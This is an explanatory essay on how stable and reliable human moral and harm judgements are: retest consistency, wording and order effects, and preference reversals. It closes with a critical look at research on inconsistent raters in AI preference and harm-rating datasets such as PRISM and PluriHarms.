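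The easy pairs serve as a check on carelessness. If people had been clicking at random or misreading the screen 14% of the time, they would have made similar errors on the easy pairs, but they departed from their usual choice on those pairs at most 1% of the time. They also had to confirm each choice in a pop-up window, and for the repeated pairs they went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

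The 86% stability figure can't be compared directly with the 74.5% for hate-speech labels, because the two measure different things. Someone who picks A 86% of the time will give the same answer on two randomly chosen occasions only about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). The average across participants is slightly higher, at about 80%, because some never wavered on these pairs and others wavered a lot. The participants were therefore only somewhat more consistent on hard kidney cases than the hate-speech raters were on their mix of easy and hard texts.

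Only 5 of the 52 people in the analysis chose the same patient every time in all six pairs. On the controversial pairs, individuals' stability ranged from 100% to 50%, which means choosing each patient equally often.

The first experiment was smaller, with 19 people in the analysis. Only one of the three pairs of patients meant to be controversial divided them, and stability on that pair was 89.7%. On the other two, more than 90% of choices favoured the same patient, and stability was about 94% and 95%. Both samples are small and exclude people who answered fewer than half of the questions. Keswani and colleagues have since run a larger study of kidney choices.

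### Close calls and slow answers

People took longer to answer when they departed from their usual choice. In the most evenly divided pair, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for answers that matched the usual choice. The other two controversial pairs showed the same pattern with smaller gaps. So rushing doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. Discarding quick answers wouldn't help either, since average stability was 93.1% over all the repeated pairs in this experiment and 92.1% among answers that took at least nine seconds.

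Complexity doesn't explain much either. One of the easy pairs differed in all five features, as the controversial pairs did, yet people's choices on it were still 99% stable. Stability seems to depend on whether the features favour different patients. In that easy pair, the favoured patient would gain 15 more years of life, had more dependents and had waited longer. The other patient's only advantage was being able to work ten more hours a week.

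The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's choices to give every patient a score, and used the gap between two patients' scores to measure how close the decision was. On the controversial pairs, participants' choices were more stable when the gap was larger (a correlation of 0.43), as the model predicts.

The scores came partly from the same repeated choices, which weakens the evidence that people wavered on cases they found hard. If someone wavers on a pair, the model will tend to give those two patients similar scores, and this produces some of the correlation. Nobody asked the participants how difficult they found each case. Still, the longer response times are separate evidence that people wavered on the hard ones.

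People who change their answer in a close case may be indifferent between the options. Someone who thinks two patients have equal claims could choose A on Monday and B on Tuesday without any change in their values. The researchers accept this possibility but point out that the patients themselves would care which of them was chosen.

### Do people follow the same rule each day?

The researchers also trained a separate predictive model on each participant's choices in each session, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients, not just the repeated ones. In the larger experiment, two models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 79.6% of pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73.4%.

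People appeared to agree with themselves only about six points more often than with strangers, but this probably understates their consistency. Each model of a person's session learned from at most 60 choices, while the models used to compare different people drew on all of a person's sessions and so were less noisy.

A better comparison is an imaginary participant who always applies one fixed rule, such as favouring whoever has waited longest and using the other features only to break ties. Models of this participant agreed across sessions on 88.6% of pairs. Small samples alone can therefore produce more than 11 points of disagreement, and models of real people disagreed by about nine points more. The researchers take this extra disagreement as evidence that participants changed how they made decisions between sessions, but random wavering on close calls would also produce some of it, even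 if people's priorities stayed the same.

### Ratings of algorithms

Participants in all of these studies judged what a person should do or who should receive something. Researchers also ask people whether an algorithm is fair, for example by having them choose which mathematical definition of fairness it should satisfy. No published study seems to have asked the same people the same questions about algorithmic fairness twice. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* notes that surveys of moral preferences for AI almost always ask each person only once.

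The kidney choices are probably the closest substitute, since they also involve allocating something scarce among people with competing claims. They suggest that ratings of algorithms would be stable where one option is clearly fairer and unstable where two reasonable ideas of fairness conflict. But a kidney patient is easier to picture than a difference in error rates between two groups, and people who don't fully understand a question may change their answers more often.

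## How far do wording, order and surrounding items change the answer?

Changing the wording or order of moral questions usually shifts people's answers a little, but changing the form of the question can shift them a lot. Earlier items can also change what people judge acceptable. Tiredness and time pressure have had little consistent effect in experiments, and the evidence that mood matters is weak.

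### Lives saved or lives lost

In a 1993 experiment by Petrinovich and colleagues, participants considered a runaway trolley that would kill five people unless someone diverted it onto a side track, where it would kill one. Half read that throwing the switch would result in one person's death, and the other half that it would result in five people being saved. The consequences were identical, but the two groups differed quite strongly in how much they agreed with throwing the switch, according to *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of such experiments on the Effective Altruism Forum.

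Most effects of this kind are smaller. McDonald et al. (2021) pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that described the same moral choice in positive or negative terms. Where separate groups read the two versions, their answers differed by 0.50 standard deviations on average. Published effects tend to be too large because studies that find nothing often stay unpublished, and correcting for this reduced the difference to 0.22. If answers follow a bell curve and people are evenly split on an act, a difference of 0.22 would raise approval from 50% to about 59%, and the uncorrected 0.50 would raise it to about 69%.

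Order has a similar influence. People tend to judge diverting the trolley more harshly if they have just considered pushing a man in front of it. The forum survey found that order mostly affects borderline cases, and that earlier cases make later judgements stricter but not more lenient. It reported signs of unpublished null results here too, but concluded that the effect was probably real.

Expertise doesn't seem to prevent these effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that order and wording affected judgements of such scenarios even among academic experts on the issues involved. The experts who labelled abuse in *ConvAbuse* were very consistent over time, but they were applying a category under supervision. A philosopher judging a trolley problem has to decide which considerations matter, so wording may influence the answer more.

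### How many individuals change their answer?

Comparing two groups that each see a different wording doesn't show how many people would change their answer if the wording changed. Suppose 60% of one group approve of an act under the first wording and 50% of the other approve under the second. If the second wording only moves people from approval to disapproval, 10% would change their answer. But the group results would be the same if 50% of people approved only under the first wording, 40% only under the second, and 10% under both. In that case, 90% would change their answer.

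In general, if the shares approving are *p* and *q*, the share of people who would change lies between these limits:

|p − q| ≤ share who change ≤ the smaller of (p + q) and (2 − p − q)

Even two groups with identical results could hide a lot of changed answers, as long as the changes in each direction cancelled out.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, report that all earlier experiments on moral framing (the effect of presenting the same moral question in different ways) had compared separate groups. They instead tested four types of framing effect within the same people, so they could see whose answers changed. They concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgements. Other judgements may be more stable, since the survey of order effects also found cases on which people's answers barely moved.

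If a study asks the same people twice and changes the wording in between, some would have changed their answers anyway. In the week-long study of dilemmas, 14% of verdicts changed even though the wording stayed the same. The fairest test would therefore also need a group that sees the same wording both times. People may also recognise the question and repeat their first answer to seem consistent, which would hide part of the effect of wording.

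### Choosing one option and valuing the other

The form of the question can produce a more serious inconsistency, called a preference reversal, in which someone chooses A over B but puts a higher value on B. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported the classic case in 1971. They offered people pairs of gambles. In a simplified version, one gamble gives a 90% chance of winning $10 and the other a 10% chance of winning $90. Many people chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one.

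Economists found this hard to accept, because someone who values the second gamble more ought to choose it. In 1979 David Grether and Charles Plott tried to make the reversals disappear. People might not have thought hard about imaginary bets, so Grether and Plott had some participants play for real money. The reversals persisted. Paying raters more for careful answers may therefore not remove similar inconsistencies from judgements of harm.

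Moral judgements can reverse in the same way. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) ran six studies with 719 people in total. They used pairs of dilemmas in which someone kills one person to save others. In one, the killing is direct and gruesome but saves 100 people, while in the other it is indirect and saves five. The researchers varied how they asked which act was more right.

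Some participants chose between the two acts. Others did a matching task, in which one of the numbers was missing and they filled in the number that would make the two acts equally right. If a participant writes that the direct killing would have to save 20 people, this implies that the direct killing is the better act when it saves 100.

The team's conference poster, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (2023), reports that participants favoured the direct killing in 60% of pairs when they chose between the two options, but in 92% when they filled in the number. In a comparison of rating and matching, the figures were 53% for rating and 93% for matching.

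These were separate groups, so the researchers also tested 134 students twice, about two weeks apart. The students favoured the direct killing in 53% of pairs when choosing or rating and in 86% when matching, so at least about a third of the judgements must have differed between the two tasks. Students who said they trusted their intuition were somewhat more likely to reverse their judgements (correlation 0.24).

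This is a contradiction only if the tasks measure the same judgement. In a companion paper on medical ethics, *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, Lemli and Landy (2025) argue that they do. A person can sensibly pay more for one product while preferring to own another, but it makes little sense to say that an act is both more and less ethical than its alternative. However, the matching task assumes that some number of lives would make the two killings equal. Someone who thinks that no number could justify the direct killing has no natural way to say so, and may just write down a plausible number. I'd therefore be wary of treating that number as the participant's real moral view, though it still shows how much the answer depends on the question.

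*Forbidden, Permissible, or Required?* (Hamblen, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) found similar reversals when 115 people were asked how strongly they believed that an act was forbidden, permissible or required. The researchers first ran six pretests with 244 people to find a wording that produced answers matching people's plain verdicts consistently enough. A developer who writes one harm question and uses it for a whole dataset hasn't checked whether the answers match in this way.

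### What this means for mixing comparisons and ratings

AI developers rarely use matching tasks, so agreement between choices and ratings is more relevant to them. In these experiments the two mostly agreed. The students in the two-week study favoured the direct killing in 54% of pairs when choosing and 52% when rating.

Lemli and Landy found the same with pairs of treatment programmes for a fictional cancer, where one programme saved more patients and the other spared them a painful symptom. Participants favoured the programme that saved more lives in 57% of pairs when choosing and 62% when rating. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the samples were too small to rule out a modest difference. The researchers had also excluded 102 of the original 251 people because, in a simple check, they said a programme was more ethical than one that was better in every respect.

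Whether people see the two options side by side seems to matter more. In a separate experiment, participants who saw the programmes together gave more weight to survival rates than those who saw them one at a time. A survival rate of 84% is hard to judge without another rate to compare it with, whereas a painful symptom sounds bad on its own. Lemli and Landy point out that earlier studies in which choices and ratings disagreed usually didn't separate the two factors, because people chose between options side by side but rated them separately.

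Landy and colleagues found a similar pattern in the dilemmas. People who saw only direct killings gave them an average rightness rating of 0.13, and people who saw only indirect killings gave those 1.32. When people saw both, the averages were 0.59 for direct killings and 0.50 for indirect ones. With a gap that small, it's safer to say that a clear difference disappeared than to call it a full reversal, as the researchers do.

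AI datasets often combine the same two factors. Raters usually compare two responses side by side, but they often label or rate harm one response at a time. No experiment here tested AI responses, so the following example is an inference. One response politely recommends twice the safe dose of a painkiller, while another gives the right dose but adds a crude insult. Raters who see each response alone would notice the insult more easily than the unsafe dose. They might give the insulting response a worse score, yet pick the other as more harmful once they can compare the doses.

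A developer might turn such ratings into comparisons by counting the better-rated response as the winner, then add them to the side-by-side choices. If the polite response wins 70% of the comparisons made from ratings and 30% of an equal number of direct choices, it wins half of the combined comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model would then give both responses the same score, even though neither group of raters thought they were equally harmful, and the developer couldn't detect the conflict from the score. Ratings made side by side are probably safer to combine with choices, but a developer should still record which kind of question produced each judgement and check whether the two kinds agree.

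### When unethical proposals become rare

People also judge cases differently when they see them together. Most people approve of diverting a runaway trolley but disapprove of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. Barak-Corren et al. (2016) found that people who considered the two cases together tended to accept both acts or reject both.

Earlier items can also influence people's answers. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked participants to act as members of a review board and decide which of 240 proposed studies scientists should be allowed to carry out. Other people had already rated the proposals from very ethical to very unethical. After 96 decisions, unethical proposals became less frequent for one group, while the mix stayed the same for the other.

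The researchers compared each group's first 48 decisions with its last 48. In the group with the unchanged mix, people rejected ambiguous proposals about as often at the end as at the start. In the group where clearly unethical proposals became rare, people rejected more ambiguous ones at the end, having started to count milder proposals as unethical.

This happened with much simpler judgements as well. When blue dots became rare in a series of 1,000 dots, people began to call purple dots blue. Telling participants that blue dots would become rarer didn't prevent the shift, and neither did asking them to be consistent or paying them for it. When blue dots became more common, the shift went the other way. The researchers tried these variations only with the dots, so we don't know whether a warning would work better for ethical judgements. But since even payment didn't keep people's judgements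 of colour consistent, telling raters to keep the same standard of harm is unlikely to be enough.

Other research suggests the direction of the effect depends on feedback. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large group of online volunteers judged images of skin lesions. Volunteers who were told after each image whether they were right became less willing to report a problem when problems were rare. Without feedback, there was only a weak shift in the direction Levari and colleagues found, and it could have been due to chance. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* also describes reliable biases in both directions. Harm raters seldom have an agreed right answer to learn from, so their situation is probably closer to the review board's, but the effect may be small.

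### Would raters become stricter as a model improves?

If Levari and colleagues' result carries over to harm labels, raters who see fewer and fewer harmful outputs should become stricter about borderline ones. This is an inference, because participants in the experiment judged research proposals in a single sitting, not AI outputs over months.

In a hypothetical example, a first batch of 1,000 outputs contains 300 clearly harmful ones and 200 borderline ones. Raters label all of the clearly harmful outputs and a quarter of the borderline ones as harmful, 350 in total. After the developer trains the model, the next batch contains only 50 clearly harmful outputs but still 200 borderline ones. If raters kept the same standard, they would label 100 outputs as harmful. If they now label half of the borderline outputs as harmful, the total is 150, and the model appears to have improved less than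 it has.

Borderline outputs made up one in seven of those labelled harmful in the first batch (50 of 350) but two in three in the second (100 of 150). Their share would have risen to half even if the raters had kept the same standard, but it rose further because they became stricter. A model trained on the second batch would learn mainly to avoid borderline content, which could make it refuse reasonable requests.

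Comparisons should be less vulnerable to shifts in what raters count as harmful. A rater who picks the more harmful of two responses doesn't have to decide where harm begins, so a stricter threshold won't necessarily change the choice. Yes/no labels, which developers also use to test finished models, depend directly on that threshold.

The review-board result also seems to conflict with the order effects in trolley problems. In the trolley problems, considering a shocking act made people stricter about a milder one, but in the review-board study, a steady supply of bad proposals kept people more lenient about ambiguous ones. One possible explanation is that people feel they should treat two similar trolley problems alike, while a long series of unrelated proposals mostly changes what seems normal. Either effect could occur when people judge a queue of AI outputs, and it's hard to predict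 which would be stronger.

### Tired, hurried or disgusted raters

A tired rater may judge differently from a fresh one. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, pooled 68 studies, with 14,003 participants, that tested this and related ideas on sacrificial dilemmas. Some researchers tired people out or deprived them of sleep. Others made them memorise dot patterns while they judged, hurried them, or told them to think carefully.

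According to an influential theory, people who have the time and energy to think should be more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. The average effect was in that direction but tiny, at 0.06 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12), and not statistically significant. It wasn't significant for the most emotionally difficult dilemmas either. Results varied a lot, even between measurements in the same study, so tiredness or haste may still matter in particular cases.

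Developers who overwork their raters could still get less reliable individual judgements. The analysis looked for a shift in one direction, but if tired people make more random mistakes in both directions, their average answer could stay the same. Tired raters may also be more likely to misread a long response than a short, vivid dilemma.

Research on disgust has fared worse. In one early experiment, researchers hypnotised people to feel disgust at a particular word, then had them read about Dan, a student who picks discussion topics that appeal to both professors and students. Some condemned him, and one explained that "it just seems like he's up to something". Other researchers exposed people to foul smells or unpleasant film clips, or had them wash their hands to feel clean.

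*The (un)reliability of moral judgments* lists 29 results from experiments on whether disgust or cleanliness affects moral judgment. Some of the early studies had only about 20 people per group, and several direct replications failed. The pattern of results also suggested that many null findings had never been published. The paper concludes that the evidence doesn't support an effect. These results are little help in predicting whether raters who read disturbing material all day become harsher or more hardened, which is a more serious question.

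### Beside ordinary week-to-week variation

The table shows how far each influence would move approval of an act on which people are evenly split. The first three rows are pooled results converted using a bell curve, and the last two are differences that Landy and colleagues measured directly.

| Change | Shift in the group's answers |
|---|---|
| Positive or negative wording, as published | 19 points |
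| Positive or negative wording, corrected for unpublished results | 9 points |
| Tiredness, distraction, haste or instructions to think | 2 points |
| Rating instead of choosing | 2 points |
| Filling in a number instead of choosing or rating | 33 points |

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong had participants judge the same dilemmas twice, a week apart, and 14% of verdicts reversed even though each participant saw the dilemmas in the same order both times. They suggest that mood or circumstances on the day might explain some of the reversals, but they didn't test this. In the table, only the matching task and the wording effect as published produce larger shifts than this week-to-week change.

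People's wavering between sessions largely cancels out across the group, whereas a wording effect shifts the overall result. On an evenly split question with a correlation of 0.66, the bell-curve model of retests predicts that about 27% of people will change sides between sessions even if the wording stays the same, with about 13.5% moving each way. Adding a wording effect of 0.22 standard deviations in the second session raises the total to only about 28%, but roughly 18% now move towards the answer that the wording favours and fewer than 10% move away from it.

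A developer who only checked how often raters repeat their answers would therefore hardly notice the wording effect. Hiring more raters wouldn't remove it either. On a question that would split raters evenly if worded neutrally, the majority of 100 independent raters would still pick the answer the wording favours about 95% of the time, even though much of the individual wavering would cancel out.

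## Does a changed answer mean carelessness, no opinion or a change of mind?

A changed answer can mean any of the three, and two answers from the same person rarely show which. Carelessness and lasting changes of mind seem to explain only part of the inconsistency researchers find. The rest could come from vague questions, or from people who have no opinion or work out an answer on the spot. Political scientists and psychologists have argued over these explanations since the 1960s. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply these explanations to AI training data in *Position* and argue that many recorded preferences may not be preferences at all.

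The explanation matters to developers because each one calls for a different response. They can discard an answer from someone with no opinion, but they should rewrite a vague question, and if a rater has changed their mind they should use the newer answer. The explanations also predict different things:

| Explanation | What we should see |
|---|---|
| Carelessness | Changed answers on easy items as well as hard ones |
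| No opinion | Answers no better than guesses, however often we ask |
| Vague question | Answers that vary around a usual one, and vary less when the question is clearer |
| Answer built on the spot | Answers that shift in a predictable direction with wording and context |
| Change of mind | Later answers that match the new one |

Carelessness is the easiest of the three explanations to test. In the two-week kidney study, people changed their answers on hard pairs of patients but rarely on easy ones, which is evidence against carelessness.

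### No opinion, or a vague question?

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse analysed interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people changed their answers on some policy questions, such as whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Answers four years apart differed about as much as answers two years apart. If people had been gradually revising their views, the four-year difference should have been larger. Converse concluded that some people held firm opinions on such questions, while many others had none and answered more or less at random.

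Researchers call answers from people who have no real opinion non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the distribution of answers changes dramatically when a survey adds an "I don't know" option. A worker who has to pick the more harmful of two responses can't answer "I don't know".

Christopher Achen, another political scientist, replied in 1975 with an analysis of the same interviews. He argued that most people did have stable opinions and that the questions were imprecise. Someone with a firm view on public housing may still be unsure how to answer a question that lumps it together with electric power. Once Achen corrected for this imprecision statistically, the underlying opinions looked very stable. The noise in people's answers also had little to do with how educated or politically interested they were, although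 we would expect a stronger link if it came from people who had never thought about the issues.

The two explanations are hard to tell apart because they can predict the same results. Suppose opinion on a yes/no question is evenly split, and 70% of people repeat their answer in a second interview. Perhaps 40% have firm opinions and never change their answer, while the other 60% answer at random and match their first answer half the time. Or perhaps everyone has an opinion and gives their usual answer about 82% of the time (0.82² + 0.18² is about 0.70). A third interview doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict that 55% of people will give the same answer all three times. Over ten interviews, though, the first predicts that 40% will never change their answer, and the second predicts only 13%.

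The kidney study comes closest to this test, because participants judged the same pair up to 20 times. On the hard pairs, they ranged from always choosing the same patient to choosing each equally often, so neither explanation fits well on its own. They also answered more slowly when they departed from their usual choice, which counts against the idea that they had no view and were picking at random.

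If Converse is right about a harm question, developers who drop the raters who change their answers remove only noise, but if Achen is right, they remove people who have real views and were asked a bad question.

### Answers built from whatever comes to mind

The political scientist John Zaller offered a third explanation in 1992. He argued that people have many considerations in mind, some of them conflicting, and answer from whichever they are thinking of at the time. Slovic, one of the psychologists who discovered preference reversals, argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference while answering instead of recalling one they already have.

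Suppose a rater reads a response that explains how to open a locked door without a key. She calls it harmful if she thinks of burglars and safe if she thinks of someone locked out of their own home. If burglars come to mind three times out of four, she will answer "harmful" 75% of the time and repeat her previous label about 63% of the time. A vague question could produce the same figures. But Zaller's explanation predicts that she will be more likely to answer "harmful" if the previous item she rated was about a burglary.

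The effects of wording and order on moral judgement therefore fit Zaller's and Slovic's accounts better than Converse's or Achen's. Most of those effects are small, but what comes to mind can also vary from day to day when the wording stays the same.

A constructed preference can still be useful for training. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that a developer can reasonably train on it. They object when the choice varies with something the model shouldn't learn, such as the order of the responses, or when the person had no preference.

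### Does the new answer last?

In 2020, the sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey found a way to separate lasting change from temporary fluctuation. Suppose someone opposes a policy in one interview and supports it in the next. If they have changed their mind, their second answer should predict their answer in a third interview better than their first does. If their answers fluctuate around a settled view, the first two should predict the third equally well, because neither is more up to date.

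Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the US General Social Survey, which interviewed some people three times between 2006 and 2014. Most of the change looked temporary. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, and on questions about public behaviour and high-profile issues.

The retests of moral dilemmas support the same conclusion, since people who had reversed a verdict once were much more likely to reverse it again.

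However, this test can't identify the cause of temporary changes. If someone answers at random, their first and second answers also predict the third equally well, because neither predicts it at all. Also, most people have had years to settle their views on the topics in a national survey, but a rater may never have thought about whether a chatbot should explain how to pick a lock.

### Four kinds of answer in AI training data

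Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a dataset records a choice or a score whether or not the rater has a preference. They argue that developers should find out which answers reflect genuine preferences before deciding how to combine them. A genuine preference should hold over time and across equivalent wordings of the question, predict what the person actually chooses, and fit with their related attitudes.

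They looked for inconsistent ratings in PluriHarms, a set of harm ratings, and in PRISM. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues built PRISM from 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). Participants chose their own topics and rated each response on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100, which participants didn't see.

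Ghafouri and colleagues counted two scores as inconsistent if the same person gave them to similar items and they differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, the response and the model were all identical. The researchers sorted these 44 into four categories:

| Category | Meaning | Example, with one person's scores | Cases |
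|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference to report | An ordinary greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the item or misunderstands the task | A response that only repeats the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 |
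| Genuine preference, still unsettled | The rater cares about the issue but hasn't reached a firm view | Agreement that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 |

The researchers would train without reservation only on genuine preferences. They would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask better questions where people construct their preferences, and fix the task or screen raters where there are artifacts.

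Consistency checks can miss differences in how raters understand a question. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. If each sticks to their own meaning, both will pass a retest, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values.

### What the 44 repeats can show

The 44 cases show that people sometimes give very different scores to the same thing, but not how often. The researchers selected them because the scores differed by at least 15 points, and they don't report how many identical repeats received similar scores. The larger figure of 136 pairs doesn't show how often either, because only 65 of them had identical responses. In the other 71, people may have scored one response higher because it was better.

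A second PRISM figure needs even more caution. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the typical rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own similar pairs, although the overall rate was only 20%. A robustness check in the appendix gives a similar rate, 54.9%, for a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs. The pairs in this pool may be answers to the same prompt. In each PRISM conversation, up to four models answered the opening prompt, which gives up to six pairs per conversation and about 48,000 in the whole dataset. If so, most of the measured inconsistency is raters giving different scores to better and worse answers, as the task required.

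Ghafouri and colleagues treat the 44 repeats as ratings from different occasions, but some may come from a single turn of a conversation. After the opening turn, participants always rated two responses from the same model, and the model could easily have given the same short reply twice. In one of the 44 cases, a participant thanked the model for its advice and scored the same reply, which mentioned investing their money, both 100 and 50. That exact exchange is unlikely to have occurred in two separate conversations.

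Someone who sees the same reply twice on one screen may assume that the scores should differ. Four of the published examples also include a score of exactly 50. If the slider started in the middle, some participants may have scored one copy and not moved the slider for the other. Such differences would reflect confusion or carelessness, and we couldn't infer from them whether the participants had an opinion.

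The sorting also depended on the researchers' judgement. They asked, among other things, whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content. They decided that nobody could have one about a greeting, so they classified all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes. They present the close match between content and category as support for their scheme, but they had partly used the content to assign the categories.

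Only four of the 44 cases involved ethical, political or moral questions, and none of those four was a non-attitude. All the non-attitudes came from greetings, other pleasantries and factual questions, so they are weak evidence that raters have no opinion about harm or fairness, which would be more worrying for AI training.

### Seven pairs of prompts

PluriHarms studied judgements of harm, but nobody rated the same prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues instead compared ratings of seven pairs of similar prompts. One researcher judged that in three pairs the prompts made the same request in different words, and that in the other four one prompt was more harmful than the other.

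Some of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings match what the researchers expected. They thought, for example, that a request for students' personal details should count as more harmful than a question about how a school records grades. In about 106 of the 240 cases, the rater scored the supposedly worse prompt more than 15 points higher. A stricter count in the same paper includes only gaps of more than 30 points on equivalent pairs and gaps of more than 15 points against the expected direction on the other pairs. By that count, 78 of the 673 ratings (11.6%) were inconsistent.

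In the most dramatic example, raters scored two prompts about a nuclear reactor. The first was a request for steps to override the boron controls and rapidly increase reactivity while ignoring alarms. The second was a request for a plan to maximise power output by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. One rater gave the first prompt 100 and the second 0, and 22 of the 91 raters scored the two prompts more than 30 points apart.

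Ghafouri and colleagues consider the two requests identical and conclude that the rater responded to the wording. But "maximise power output" sounds like a normal engineering goal, so a rater might reasonably find it less alarming. Li and colleagues, who created PluriHarms, had a language model write 11 versions of each original prompt, graded from benign to harmful, and kept at most two of them. If the reactor prompts came from the same original, the model may have written one as the more harmful version.

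In the other technical pair, a security researcher and a student of penetration testing ask how to reverse-engineer an app. Of the 90 raters, 20 gave the two prompts scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost the same (48.2 and 49.3), whereas the average for the reactor prompts fell from 79.6 to 64.7. A wording that sounds more dangerous should push most people's ratings in the same direction, as seems to have happened with the reactor. The changes in the app ratings went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, which looks more like people wavering on a question they found unclear.

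To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how much ratings change when the wording stays the same. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey with reworded prompts, but it had only 15 participants and two pairs of harm prompts.

### Are steadier raters stricter?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistent raters were also more lenient. When they split the PluriHarms raters in half by consistency, the more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and their average harm rating was −0.65. If this pattern reflects unstable judgement, averaging everyone's ratings would make content look safer than the most consistent raters think it is.

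But inconsistency here doesn't mean changing an answer. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance for random sets of the same size from all that rater's scores

A low ratio means that a rater gave similar scores to different prompts on the same theme. Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts with different levels of harm. A careful rater who scores a question about preventing self-harm differently from a request for methods of self-harm could therefore get a high ratio and still give the same scores next week.

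The limits of the scale can also produce the link with severity. For example, two raters might agree perfectly about which prompts are worse and never change their minds. One adds 40 points to a common severity score and the other subtracts 40, but both must stay between 0 and 100.

| | Six self-harm prompts | Six everyday prompts | Ratio for self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common severity score | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | |
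| Strict rater | 80, 90, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 0.16 |
| Lenient rater | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 1.11 |

The strict rater's self-harm scores cluster at 100, and the lenient rater's everyday scores cluster at 0. The lenient rater therefore appears about seven times as inconsistent, although both follow a fixed rule. A retest would show how much of the real 13-point gap arose this way, which this example can't. If lenient raters really are less stable, they should change more of their answers when they rate the same prompts again.

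The claim that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts has similar problems. The researchers simulated panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Panels of more consistent raters gave a different label from panels drawn from all raters on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and panels of less consistent raters did so on 11. The 18.6% figure probably comes from adding these together, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. If so, only 17 of the 28 flips result from filtering out the less consistent raters.

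Some labels would flip however the raters were divided, because small panels often disagree. If 60% of raters consider a prompt harmful, two random panels of five will reach different majorities about 43% of the time. A fairer test would compare the result with that of a random split. The steadier raters were also stricter, so keeping only them would change some labels from "safe" to "harmful", whether or not the new labels were better. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves a reward model.

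In the same study, raters' age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in how inconsistent they were, much as Achen found with survey answers. The variance between harm themes was more than four times the variance between raters (0.036 against 0.008). This counts against the idea that a few bad raters cause the problem. However, some themes may contain prompts that vary more in severity, which would raise everyone's ratio.

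### How the researchers answer their critics

Widespread carelessness among raters is unlikely. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies remain among people who pass attention checks and do well on unambiguous items. In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues excluded the eight people who failed a check, and the remaining raters gave clearly harmful test prompts an average score of 92 and clearly benign ones an average of 7. But someone can pass three checks and still misread one prompt out of 150, and a score of 0 for a reactor prompt could be such a slip.

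Statisticians might object that they can already handle noisy raters, for instance by estimating each person's error rate. The researchers reply that answers with no information in them need different treatment from answers that depend on the wording, and that a single measure of noise would hide the difference. That seems right, and the debate between Converse and Achen shows how easily the same retest figures can hide it. The researchers also argue that ordinary noise models can't handle errors that lean towards leniency, but this argument depends on the disputed link with severity.

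A third objection is that errors average out across many raters. The researchers reply that averaging doesn't remove errors that push people in the same direction, and the experiments on wording support this. But the researchers agree that larger studies are needed to show how common these inconsistencies are and whether they noticeably affect trained models.

Some people also expect human ratings to matter less as models learn from AI feedback or from answers that a program can check. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this may happen but point out that people's judgements still shape what counts as safe or acceptable.

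### Changing one's mind while explaining it

Scores can't show what someone was thinking when their answer changed. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a kidney (*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, 2025). Participants first said which facts about patients should count, then chose between patients in three pairs and explained their reasons. The researchers took two of the pairs from the two-week kidney study because many people had changed their answers to them.

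Four of the 20 participants changed a view they had already expressed. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two reconsidered whether a patient's dependents should matter. Another had said a patient's ability to work was irrelevant, but got stuck on it while comparing two patients, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". This participant had begun to see working hours as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant.

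These participants seem to have worked out what they thought by applying a general principle to a particular case. Keswani and colleagues call this "dynamic preference construction", which is close to what Slovic described. This means their earlier answers aren't necessarily more genuine than their later ones. They weren't careless, and it would be odd to say they had no opinion. A developer who discarded them for inconsistency would lose some of the most carefully considered judgements in the study.

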